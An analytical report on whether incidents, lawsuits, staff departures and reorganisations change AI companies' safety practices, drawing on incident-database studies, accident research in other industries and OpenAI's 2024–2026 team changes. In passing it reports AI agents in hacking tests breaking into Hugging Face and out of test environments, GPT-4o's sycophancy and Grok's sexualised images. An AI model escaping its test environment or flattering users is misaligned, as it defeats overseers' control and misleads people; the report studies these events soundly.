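These five cases offer little evidence on whether press attention or a clear culprit affects how a company responds, because all five drew heavy coverage and involved a company running its own chatbot. The cases did differ in whether the company could blame someone else. Only OpenAI could have made GPT-4o sycophantic, whereas X could blame the people who typed the requests. But a company can change its practice without accepting blame, as OpenAI did when it introduced parental controls while denying that it had caused Adam Raine's death.

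Five incidents at three companies are too few to separate the effects of six features from one another, or from differences in how the companies are run. Most plausibly, companies respond quickly when the fix is easy, while repeated legal claims push a company towards more demanding measures if it is willing to make concessions. Larger collections of incidents could test this, but the existing ones are not very good.

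### Who responds in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of media reports about harms and near misses involving AI. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. They sorted the incidents by who developed the system, who deployed it and who was harmed. They then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents that the database's editors had tagged with at least one response.

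The editors meant to tag official statements in which a developer or deployer acknowledged an incident, but most of the 163 tagged reports contained something else, such as a reaction from a victim or legislator, or a quote given in response to a journalist's question. Richards and colleagues counted only five official, proactive responses. (They give the total as 64 in one passage, but their other figures fit 163.) One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. These official responses expressed an intention to learn but did not explain what the companies had learned or would do differently.

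Incidents were less likely to have a tagged response when one organisation had both developed and deployed the system (about 4%) than when neither the developer nor the deployer was known (about 15%). Single-organisation incidents made up 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with responses. Incidents with an unknown developer and deployer made up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with responses.

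For incidents with unknown developers and deployers, the tagged responses came from victims, schools, police and politicians, not from the developers. About 80% of these incidents involved deepfakes. After students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, for example, one of the girls affected campaigned for new laws, and the state promised to draft them. Richards and colleagues suggest that people demanded action partly because they had no company to pursue. The comparison rests on only about 16 incidents in one group and 14 in the other.

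Some evidence suggests that organisations are more likely to change practice when they face legal risk. In seven of the incidents that drew a response, an organisation harmed users with a system it had both developed and deployed. In three of these, the organisation was held to account by legislators or under existing laws. In the other four, the responses were mostly insubstantial, although one company temporarily disabled some features. Detroit's police changed their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

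Who was harmed may matter too. Microsoft began an official investigation within a month when its AI harmed an organisation, but published a blog post after its chatbot Tay harmed users. These are only two cases, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

The database has serious limits as evidence about safety practices. It relies almost entirely on English-language media, which favour surprising stories, and a few editors submitted a large share of the reports. It also tags public reactions as responses, whether or not the company added a safeguard, so a vague apology would count as a response but a fix made quietly would not.

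### Self-driving cars and deepfakes

A better test would measure whether harm falls after a company or government acts. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, using 75 self-driving car incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between July 2014 and February 2025. They chose 17 events that might have changed the number of incidents: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three deployment milestones. For each event, they compared the average level of reported incidents in the six months before and the six months after. They also corrected for the apparent effects that arise by chance when a study runs many tests.

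None of the 17 events had a statistically significant effect. Abraham and colleagues expected nine events to be followed by more incidents and eight by fewer. The number of incidents moved in the expected direction after six events, moved in the opposite direction after eight, and changed little after three.

Abraham and colleagues argue that the null result is informative because companies responded so quickly. Uber suspended its tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, so the six months after the crash included both the shock and the response. They may be right, but the data are too sparse to show it. The database contained no self-driving incidents in 57% of months and never more than four in one month. A comparison of two six-month periods would detect only very large effects, so the null result is consistent with a quick response, a slow response or no response. Researchers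 studying airlines, rockets and mines have had much longer accident records.

The AI Incident Database also tracks crashes poorly. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision, so Abraham and colleagues could compare media-reported incidents with a more complete count. The monthly correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. One of the clearest effects in the official figures came after the company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, when its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly none. In the database, the suspension appears to have slightly increased incidents, because the press was writing more about the company.

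Deepfake incidents followed a different pattern. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 of them from March 2017 to September 2025, adjusting for press interest and the availability of deepfake software. The adjusted level of incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. This finding depends partly on how the period is divided. With a finer division, the adjusted level for February to September 2025 was close to the long-run average, because the availability of the software had grown even faster than the number of reported incidents.

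They also tested 22 laws, platform policies and other measures against deepfakes by comparing incidents in the three months before and after each one. Most, including the EU's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, had no significant effect. A TikTok policy update in August 2020 preceded a significant fall in incidents, while a contest Facebook ran to improve deepfake detection preceded a significant rise. Neither result deserves much weight, because the database contained only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month around that time, so each comparison probably covered one or two incidents.

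Abraham and colleagues attribute the difference between self-driving cars and deepfakes to control. A few companies run self-driving cars under government permits, so a regulator knows whom to contact and the company can take its cars off the road. Anonymous users have the deepfake software, and nobody can recall it. This explanation is sensible, and it helps us understand what Richards and colleagues found. When a developer can be identified, a change of practice is possible, but it often doesn't happen without some other pressure.

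The Grok case suggests that central control over a system is not enough to change practice. Grok's sexualised images were deepfakes, but one company, xAI, ran the system and could have blocked them at any time. Yet the outcome differed from those at Cruise and Uber, and sexualised images were still appearing months after xAI's pledge. Another difference is that companies testing cars need permits, which a government can withdraw, while xAI did not need a permit to offer an image generator.

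### Incidents that nobody discloses

All of this evidence comes from incidents that became public, so it cannot show how often incidents in general change practice. Suppose developers have 100 incidents, 20 become public, and developers change their practice after 15 of those 20. An outsider would conclude that 75% of incidents lead to change. The true figure would be 23% if developers also changed their practice after eight of the 80 hidden incidents, and 87% if they did so after 72 of them.

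The effect of press attention is the hardest to judge. Most incidents enter the AI Incident Database because journalists wrote about them, so it contains almost no unreported incidents for comparison. An incident that drew no coverage would probably be missing even if it had completely changed a company's practice.

Hidden incidents certainly exist. Anthropic, for example, looked for its three intrusions only after OpenAI's disclosure. If a developer found something similar and did not disclose it, researchers would be unable to count it.

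Developers also have good reason to keep quiet about incidents. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that a company that documents the harm its AI has done may be producing evidence against itself, because plaintiffs can demand its internal records in court. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and co-authored the self-driving study. He had hoped companies would share their incidents voluntarily, but after eight years this has largely not happened. Some laws now require companies to report incidents, but only the most serious or safety-critical ones.

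Legal exposure appears to have encouraged OpenAI and Character.AI to protect teenagers after incidents that were already public. But it may also discourage companies from recording incidents that are still private, which makes it harder for them to learn from what went wrong. Researchers can observe new protections much more easily than missing records, so they are likely to overestimate how much good lawsuits do.

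McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing their liability. This might well make products safer, but it would also make the influence of incidents harder to study, because new safeguards would appear with no public record of the failures that led to them.

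## What studies of accidents in other industries have measured

Airlines, railways, coal mines, rocket launches and drug companies have much fuller accident records than AI does. Researchers have used these records to estimate whether a failure makes the next one less likely, and for how long.

### The learning equation

Most of these studies relate an organisation's accident rate to what happened in earlier years. A general version of the equation, for one organisation in one year, is:

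R = a + b·F + c·O + d·E + h·X + e

- R is the accident rate, such as accidents per 100,000 flights.
- F is the organisation's own past failures, with older ones counting for less.
- O is other organisations' past failures, weighted in the same way.
- E is operating experience, such as the miles flown so far.
- X stands for other things that affect safety, such as size and profits.
- a is a baseline and e is whatever the other terms leave unexplained, including luck.

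Researchers estimate a, b, c, d and h from the data. A negative b means that organisations with more past failures have fewer later ones, which researchers call learning from one's own failures. A negative c suggests vicarious learning, or learning from other organisations' failures. Researchers don't observe the learning directly, and a better year tends to follow an unusually bad one by chance, which can look like learning.

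Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, applied a version of this equation to 310 US airlines, using 1,346 accidents and lesser safety incidents from 1983 to 1997. They gave full weight to events from one year earlier, two-thirds weight to those from two years earlier, and one-third weight to those from three years earlier. They ignored older events.

Suppose an airline had three events in each of the last three years. Then F = 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Haunschild and Sullivan estimated b at −0.041 in their basic model, so these events lower the airline's predicted rate by 6 × 0.041, or about 0.25 events per 100,000 departures. This is a modest reduction, roughly 6% of the average rate of about 4. If the airline then has a year without any events, F falls to 3 and the predicted reduction halves, and after three such years it is zero.

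### Learning from one's own failures

The variety of an airline's past events seemed to matter more than their number. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 types. An airline scored zero if all its events had the same type of cause, and higher the more evenly the causes were spread across types. An increase of one standard deviation in this score went with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, about 40% of the average rate. Once the equation included the score, b shrank to −0.022, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

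Haunschild and Sullivan think varied accidents push managers to look for deeper causes instead of blaming the pilot. One executive told them about two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, a maintenance crew forgot to replace some engine covers, and both engines lost oil in flight. The airline eventually traced both accidents to its emphasis on leaving on time.

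Airlines with more events usually have more kinds of cause, so it is hard to separate the effect of varied causes from the effect of the number of events statistically. The benefit of varied causes also did not appear at the largest airlines.

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared how past failures and past successes affected later rocket launches by companies and government space programmes. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures. Because a launch either succeeds or fails, Madsen and Desai used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of failure. Organisations with more past failures were less likely to fail later, while past successes made little difference.

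But Todd, Feast and colleagues (2024) report in *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* that more than 5% of orbital launches still fail, and that this rate has not improved significantly in fifty years. Experienced organisations could still be improving if failures by newcomers and new rockets keep the industry's overall rate from falling.

### Large failures, small failures and near misses

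Coal mining provides the best evidence that organisations learn more from large failures than from small ones. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) covers US coal mines from 1983 to 2006. The data included 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety*. A fatal accident reduced the likelihood of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years. A minor accident reduced the likelihood of a fatal one by only 7%, and only for a year.

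The 85% figure is probably imprecise because it depends on a small number of repeat accidents. An average mine has a fatal accident once in 250 years. If every mine faced that risk, about seven or eight of the 938 accidents would be followed by another at the same mine within two years by chance, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. The real numbers were probably higher, though still small, because some mines are more dangerous than others.

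The airline results point the other way. Haunschild and Sullivan rated the severity of events from 1 to 4, and each extra point in the average severity of an airline's past events was associated with about 2.2 more events per 100,000 departures later on. Severe accidents may just be a sign of a badly run airline. Among specialised airlines, which fly few types of aircraft, more severe past events were associated with fewer later ones. Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, overstate the airline findings when they cite them, along with the mining and rocket studies, as showing a clear pattern in which more severe failures lead to more learning.

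Organisations seem to learn especially little from near misses. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes a 2002 flight of the space shuttle Atlantis in which a piece of insulating foam broke off and damaged one of the boosters. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated very little. The next year, foam damage destroyed the shuttle Columbia and killed its crew of seven. NASA suspended shuttle flights, and investigators recommended 29 changes. The researcher, Desai, attributes the different responses to NASA counting the Atlantis flight as a success.

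Kristina Dahlin, a co-author of the railway studies below, told Copenhagen Business School that most errors do not lead to failures. An organisation that investigates only its failures will therefore miss most of its errors.

### Other organisations' accidents

Madsen also found that a fatal accident at one coal mine reduced the likelihood of a fatal accident at other US mines by about 2.5% to 3%. Because this reduction applies to thousands of mines, it would prevent more accidents than an 85% reduction at one mine. The industry had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5% reduction would prevent about one a year. An 85% reduction at one average mine would prevent less than a hundredth of an accident over two years. The smaller percentage is harder to trust, though, because a new law or better equipment could make all mines safer at once and be mistaken for the effect of an accident.

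Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analysed accident costs at the largest US freight railways from 1975 to 2001. They compared each railway's accident rate with its aspiration level, the performance it was aiming for. Railways further from that level, in either direction, benefited less from their own experience and more from that of other railways. Baum and Dahlin's explanation is that managers close to their target make small adjustments to what they already do, while managers far from it search more widely.

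In *My Accident or Yours?* (2025), Dahlin and Baum returned to the same industry and period to study how lessons from accidents spread. A railway could analyse its own accidents, copy another railway's response to one, adopt an outside investigator's recommendations, or follow new regulations based on patterns across many accidents. They found that railways learned more from others' accidents than from their own, and did so through outside recommendations and regulation.

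Some of what looks like learning from others' accidents may therefore be compliance with new rules. In mining, the effect of a fatal accident on other mines grew stronger three or four years later, and BYU News suggests that tighter regulation was the likely reason. The largest airlines also improved as the industry gained experience, but Haunschild and Sullivan could not tell whether this was due to technology, regulation or lessons from other airlines.

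### How quickly the lesson fades

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler's *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015) uses NASA's Challenger and Columbia disasters to develop a theory that organisations' attention swings between safety and other goals. It then tests the theory on companies that introduced drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, having to add a prominent warning to its label, or failing to win approval for a new drug.

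After a serious error, companies applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more, and published more articles linked to new clinical trials. The extra caution later declined. This suggests that managers shifted their attention from innovation to safety and back. But a company that fails to win approval may have to run more trials regardless of its managers' priorities. The study measured companies' behavior, so it cannot show that their extra caution prevented further errors.

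The other industries give some idea of how long the benefits last:

| Industry | Source of the lesson | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines | An airline's own accidents and incidents | A three-year window with declining weights fitted best |
| Coal mines | A fatal accident at the same mine | Strong for two years, gone after about five |
| Coal mines | A minor accident at the same mine | One year |
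| Rocket launches | An organisation's own failures | 89% of the knowledge remained after a year |
| Rocket launches | An organisation's own successes | 34% of the knowledge remained after a year |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. If rocket organisations kept losing knowledge from failures at a constant rate, they would still have more than half of it after five years, whereas the mines had none left by then. But in each case the lessons fade within years, even in industries where failures can be deadly.

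Staff turnover is one likely reason. According to BYU News, 37% of workers in the mining industry leave their jobs each year. If everyone at a mine were equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of those who were there for a fatal accident would still work there five years later. UT Austin News also lists reorganisations, new leaders, tension with investors, and complacency after a long period without serious errors.

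### Learning in random data

Some of these results may come from a flaw in the method. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder examined versions of the equation that count all of an organisation's past failures and successes. They simulated 1,000 attempts at a task, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. The equation still showed that past failures significantly reduced later ones, even though the simulation involved no learning.

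This happens because the count of successes rises between failures while the count of past failures stays the same. Between the third failure and the fourth, for example, the count of past failures stays at three, and the fourth failure comes when the count of successes is at its highest for that stretch. The same happens before every other failure, so in the equation, successes appear to raise the risk. Because the true risk never changes, past failures must appear to lower it to offset the growing number of successes, which looks just like learning from failure.

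Running totals can also make the usual tests of statistical significance unreliable. When Bennett and Snyder repeated the exercise with 1,000 random datasets, most produced a significant result.

Bennett and Snyder list the airline study, the rocket study and the 2007 railway study among those that use similar equations. They do not say these studies are wrong, because additional controls may reduce the problem. The airline study is probably less affected because it counted only the previous three years, which is close to the remedy they recommend. The rocket study is more worrying because it found that organisations learned from failure but hardly at all from success, which is similar to the pattern in random data. However, its allowance for fading knowledge may have reduced the problem.

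Bennett and Snyder also applied their remedy to data on about 112,000 liver transplants in the United States. If a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same centre was slightly more likely to die within a day too, and earlier deaths made no clear difference. These results show no sign of learning, but Bennett and Snyder looked back over only ten transplants, about three months at an average centre, so they would have missed learning at a hospital that took a year to improve its procedures.

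### What carries over to AI

Researchers could not estimate this equation precisely with AI data. Haunschild and Sullivan's main analysis used 1,781 observations, each covering one airline in one year. A dozen frontier developers observed for three years would provide 36. If the AI data were as noisy as the airline data, the typical error in the estimate of b would grow from 0.020 to about 0.14, more than three times the effect Haunschild and Sullivan found.

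An accident rate is also hard to define for AI. Haunschild and Sullivan divided events by departures because most accidents happen during take-off or landing, but AI has no agreed equivalent of departures. The number of customer conversations, for example, would be a poor measure of exposure to accidents in internal tests, such as the Hugging Face break-in. The choice of measure can also determine whether the rate rises or falls. If incidents double while agents' working hours triple and the number of users stays the same, the rate falls by a third per hour but doubles per user.

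Anthropic's review of its hacking tests is a rare case in which an incident rate can be calculated. There were three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about two per 100,000. If the company then halved the risk, it would expect one or two incidents in the next 141,006 runs, but it could easily get the same result by luck without any improvement. Better monitoring would complicate the comparison further, because it would detect a larger share of incidents. US airlines reported substantially more incidents after regulators introduced computerised surveillance in 1984.

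AI products also change faster than aircraft or mines. A filter that works on one model may not work on its successor, so some lessons could stop applying within months. Rules about who can stop a dangerous test should stay useful longer because they do not depend on a particular model.

The finding that organisations neglect near misses applies best to AI developers, because recognising this neglect does not require an accident rate. OpenAI let its hacking test continue after the June alert, much as NASA kept flying after the damage to Atlantis. The finding that caution fades probably applies too, since AI companies also have staff turnover and goals that compete with safety. The specific figures, such as five years for coal mines, do not apply.

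AI developers can learn from one another's accidents without waiting for a regulator, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face break-in. The railway results suggest that wider changes may depend on outside investigators and regulators. It is much less certain whether AI developers learn more from large failures than from small ones, because the results from mines and airlines conflict.

The drug study may be the most useful template for research on AI because it measures what companies do. Researchers could track how long developers test each model, how many safety staff they employ, or how much computing power they use for monitoring, and see whether these rise after an incident and later fall. With so few companies, the results would still resemble case studies more than statistics, but the records would be useful even in years without a severe accident.

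## Hires, departures and reorganisations

Staff turnover can cause an organisation to lose knowledge of past accidents, but it can also change how the organisation works. A newcomer may bring methods from a previous employer. Someone who leaves may criticise the company in public or found a rival that does things differently. A reorganisation may change who has the authority to stop a release, even if nobody joins or leaves. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, which since 2024 has lost or moved most of the people who led its safety teams.

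### Exit, voice and migrating managers

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman says that people disappointed by an organisation can leave, which he calls exit, or stay and try to change it, which he calls voice. Loyalty makes people more willing to stay and argue. A complaint carries more weight if the person making it might leave, but leaving ends their chance to argue from inside. Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality often leave first, so the organisation loses its most forceful critics when it most needs them.

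He also pointed out that some exits are incomplete. Parents who move their child out of a bad state school still live in a society that the school helps to educate. Similarly, a researcher who leaves an AI company because it seems reckless is still exposed to whatever the company builds. This gives former employees a reason to keep objecting, and many do.

Warren Boeker's *Executive Migration and Strategic Change* (1997) followed semiconductor companies over time and recorded when they hired senior managers from competitors. Companies were more likely to enter a product market after hiring a manager whose previous employer already competed in it. The size of the effect depended on the newcomer and on the managers already in place.

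In *Executive Migration and Institutional Change* (2002), Matthew Kraatz and James Moore studied American liberal arts colleges, many of which were adding professional programmes such as business, against their traditions. A college was more likely to add these programmes if its new president came from a college that already had them. Kraatz and Moore suggest that newcomers bring practical knowledge, different assumptions about what is acceptable, and less attachment to the old ways.

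Both studies may partly have cause and effect the wrong way round. A company that has already decided to make memory chips has a good reason to recruit someone who has made them before. Both also examined people at or near the top of an organisation, who can change more than a typical safety researcher can.

### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in late 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with several former colleagues. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that the founders were worried about OpenAI's focus on products and thought its safety measures were insufficient. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that people who disagree should pursue their own.

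Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment research since 2017, also left in 2021. He founded the Alignment Research Center, which Anthropic credits with first suggesting responsible scaling policies. His departure and the separate departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI therefore both contributed to the policy that Anthropic published in September 2023. OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework three months later.

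This is probably the largest change in safety practice attributable to departures from an AI company, but it took almost three years and came about through a rival. Amodei, Christiano and their colleagues might have persuaded OpenAI to adopt a similar policy sooner if they had stayed. Their leaving also created another competitor in the race to build powerful AI.

### The departures of 2024

A threat to leave can also work against the people trying to restrain a company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. The board's formal authority to remove him was of little use when almost all the staff were prepared to leave.

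In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike left the company. They had led Superalignment, the team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, but according to Lawfare, Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint that safety had lost out to products. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

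On 28 May, eleven days after Leike explained his resignation, OpenAI announced a board committee on safety and security. According to Fortune (2024), the committee had 90 days to evaluate the company's safeguards, and Altman was one of its members. The timing suggests that the departures had some influence, but a review did not closely match what Leike had wanted, which was more computing power and different priorities. Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards* reports that OpenAI also announced it had begun training its next model, which would have been a reason for a review anyway.

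In September 2024 OpenAI turned the committee into an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder's list of members no longer included Altman. By November 2025 the committee had the authority to halt the release of a system it considered unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever done so.

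The 2024 departures had a much clearer effect on the terms on which people left. In May, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, had refused to sign. Altman said that he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's equity. Within about a week of the report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. The change matched the complaint exactly, and OpenAI presented it as a correction. However, the departures alone did not bring it about, since OpenAI changed the terms only after a journalist had published them.

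On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because these focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to promise four things:

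- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement terms before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused that change. The company later published its policy for staff who want to raise concerns. The letter may have helped prompt this, but US senators were also pressing OpenAI about its agreements with employees.

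Meanwhile, OpenAI had fewer people left to raise such concerns. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained by August. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate. The company grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later, so on these figures the group shrank from roughly 4% of the staff to 1%. Kokotajlo's count covers only one kind of safety work, but Hirschman would have expected such a fall when the most worried people leave first.

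Miles Brundage, who led a team at OpenAI on readiness for artificial general intelligence, left in October 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he left partly because OpenAI limited what he could publish. For an AI researcher bound by confidentiality, leaving may be the only way to speak freely, whereas Hirschman treated leaving (exit) and speaking up (voice) largely as alternatives.

### The hire from Anthropic

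In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, as its head of preparedness, to lead its work on severe risks from its models. Altman said that he would work with Scandinaro to make the changes needed "across our entire company", according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. The hire looks like a good opportunity to test whether newcomers bring practices from their previous employers.

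But OpenAI had decided to strengthen this work before it chose him. Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*, reports that the company advertised the job in December 2025. Altman said this was because OpenAI would soon be working with extremely powerful models. Former employees had also been criticising the company's safety measures, and families had sued it over teenagers' suicides. Some of these pressures may have led OpenAI both to create the job and to make any safety improvements that followed, in which case the hire would not have caused those improvements.

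The post already existed. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, had set up the preparedness team in 2023, and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* reported that OpenAI moved him to other research the next year. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a substantial revision in April 2025, after Mądry's move and ten months before Scandinaro arrived, so the company could evidently rewrite its policy without either man in charge.

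No public evidence shows that Scandinaro caused any change in OpenAI's practice. The main changes of 2026 came in July and August, more than five months after he arrived but within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI did not mention him or any other individual when it explained its new safeguards on 18 August. Some of the new measures, such as automated classifiers that pass suspicious cases to more thorough checks, resemble Anthropic's. But OpenAI already had long experience of monitoring, and engineers at any large AI company could have thought of a similar design.

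Scandinaro may still have had influence that outsiders cannot see. A head of preparedness could improve tests, win arguments about staffing or persuade colleagues to take a result seriously, and public documents might not show it. There were also reasons to expect less from this hire than Boeker's results might suggest. Scandinaro had spent only nine months at Anthropic, as a member of its technical staff rather than a senior executive, and had previously been a product manager at Google DeepMind. He led the preparedness team for less than six months before OpenAI gave him a different focus.

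### The reorganisation of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving and that the company was merging its safety and research organisations. Neither change can have been a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which the agents carried out between 11 and 13 July. The warning of 5 July is also unlikely to have prompted the reorganisation, because the leaders who handled it missed its significance.

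Under the new structure, the safety teams report to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts the reorganisation as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI put safety under a research leader.

In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's responsibilities among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. On 18 August, OpenAI denied having disbanded the team, which it said had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. Constantin (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The Financial Times did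 not withdraw its report.

Both accounts describe specialists who each handle one kind of risk, but they disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. For safety, it matters more whether somebody combines their findings into one judgement about a model and can act on it. OpenAI's answer implies that Jain combines the findings, but leaves open whether she could stop a release if Glaese or another senior leader disagreed.

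OpenAI has broken up or rearranged several safety teams since 2024:

| Team | What happened | What its leader did next |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 | Leike joined Anthropic |
| AGI Readiness | OpenAI moved its staff elsewhere in October 2024 | Brundage left to work independently |
| Mission Alignment | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams | Joshua Achiam became chief futurist, then left in July 2026 |
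| Preparedness | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026; OpenAI denies this | Scandinaro moved to the risks of self-improving AI |

These teams did different work, so the table does not show OpenAI abandoning the same practice four times. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes that team's job as promoting the company's stated mission, whereas the preparedness team tested models for dangerous abilities. According to an Italian report, Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, Scandinaro's new subject was one of the dangers his old team existed to anticipate.

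Not all of that summer's departures were about safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the company also lost its chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer as it prepared to go public. One unnamed source called the changes an overdue clearing out of weak leaders. Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, had stepped back after taking leave for health reasons.

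### Should safety be part of research?

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that the merger would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. He also told staff that OpenAI was training and releasing models faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate. In August, after the preparedness changes, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly promised closer links between research, safety, security and model development, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

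The Hugging Face break-in supports part of this argument. It happened during a research test, so a separate safety team that inspected only finished models would have been too late. People who work together every day are also probably less likely to misread one another's warnings, as OpenAI's leaders did in July.

The main argument against the merger is about incentives. A research leader wants to train better models quickly, and a safety leader sometimes has to stop that work. If one person is responsible for both, that person may settle the conflict alone, without the chief executive or the board hearing about it. An independent safety team can at least make the disagreement visible. Glaese has experience in safety, having previously led OpenAI's alignment work, but she now has two goals to balance. Dividing preparedness by subject is another drawback, because a model's risks could be tolerable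 in each area and still be worrying overall.

When a company reorganises often, staff have to keep learning whom to tell about a problem, and knowledge gets lost as teams break up. Axios reports that Wired described the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's strongest models as going through a messy reorganisation just as those models were breaking out of their test environments. CTech reports that one source told the Financial Times of growing anxiety that the company's leaders were not paying enough attention. But OpenAI missed its most important warnings in June and early July, before the merger became public, so the reorganisation probably does not explain those failures.

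Gizmodo offers two explanations for Heidecke's exit. The more generous one is that OpenAI is still working out where safety checks belong in a young industry. The other is that OpenAI was removing obstacles to faster releases, though Gizmodo acknowledges it has no direct evidence for this.

OpenAI's later actions fit the generous explanation better. It halted risky work in August and again in September, and it now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause a suspicious run. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company shelved a planned Astra launch around the start of October because the model had failed safety tests.

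OpenAI was still able to halt its own work after the merger. But the company was under unusual scrutiny during those months, and an independent safety team matters most when nobody outside is paying attention. It is too early to tell whether the merged organisation would stop a valuable project under less scrutiny.

Some safety work has outlasted the person who led it. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's safety research on mental health, left in late 2025, and the company still extended its protections for teenagers in August 2026. But it was facing lawsuits over those protections, and most work on catastrophic risks has no comparable group of plaintiffs.

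### A return and more resignations

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board and the safety and security committee. He had been advising the US government on testing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would also join the company's board, but the Foundation describes his role there as non-voting observer.

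His path shows how leaving can eventually bring more influence than staying. He left in 2021, helped create a new safety practice from outside, and returned with a vote on a committee that can block releases. Few people who leave will manage this. His appointment also came after OpenAI's August changes, so he cannot have caused them from the board. The appointment is better evidence that OpenAI's priorities had already shifted, or that the company wanted to reassure its critics.

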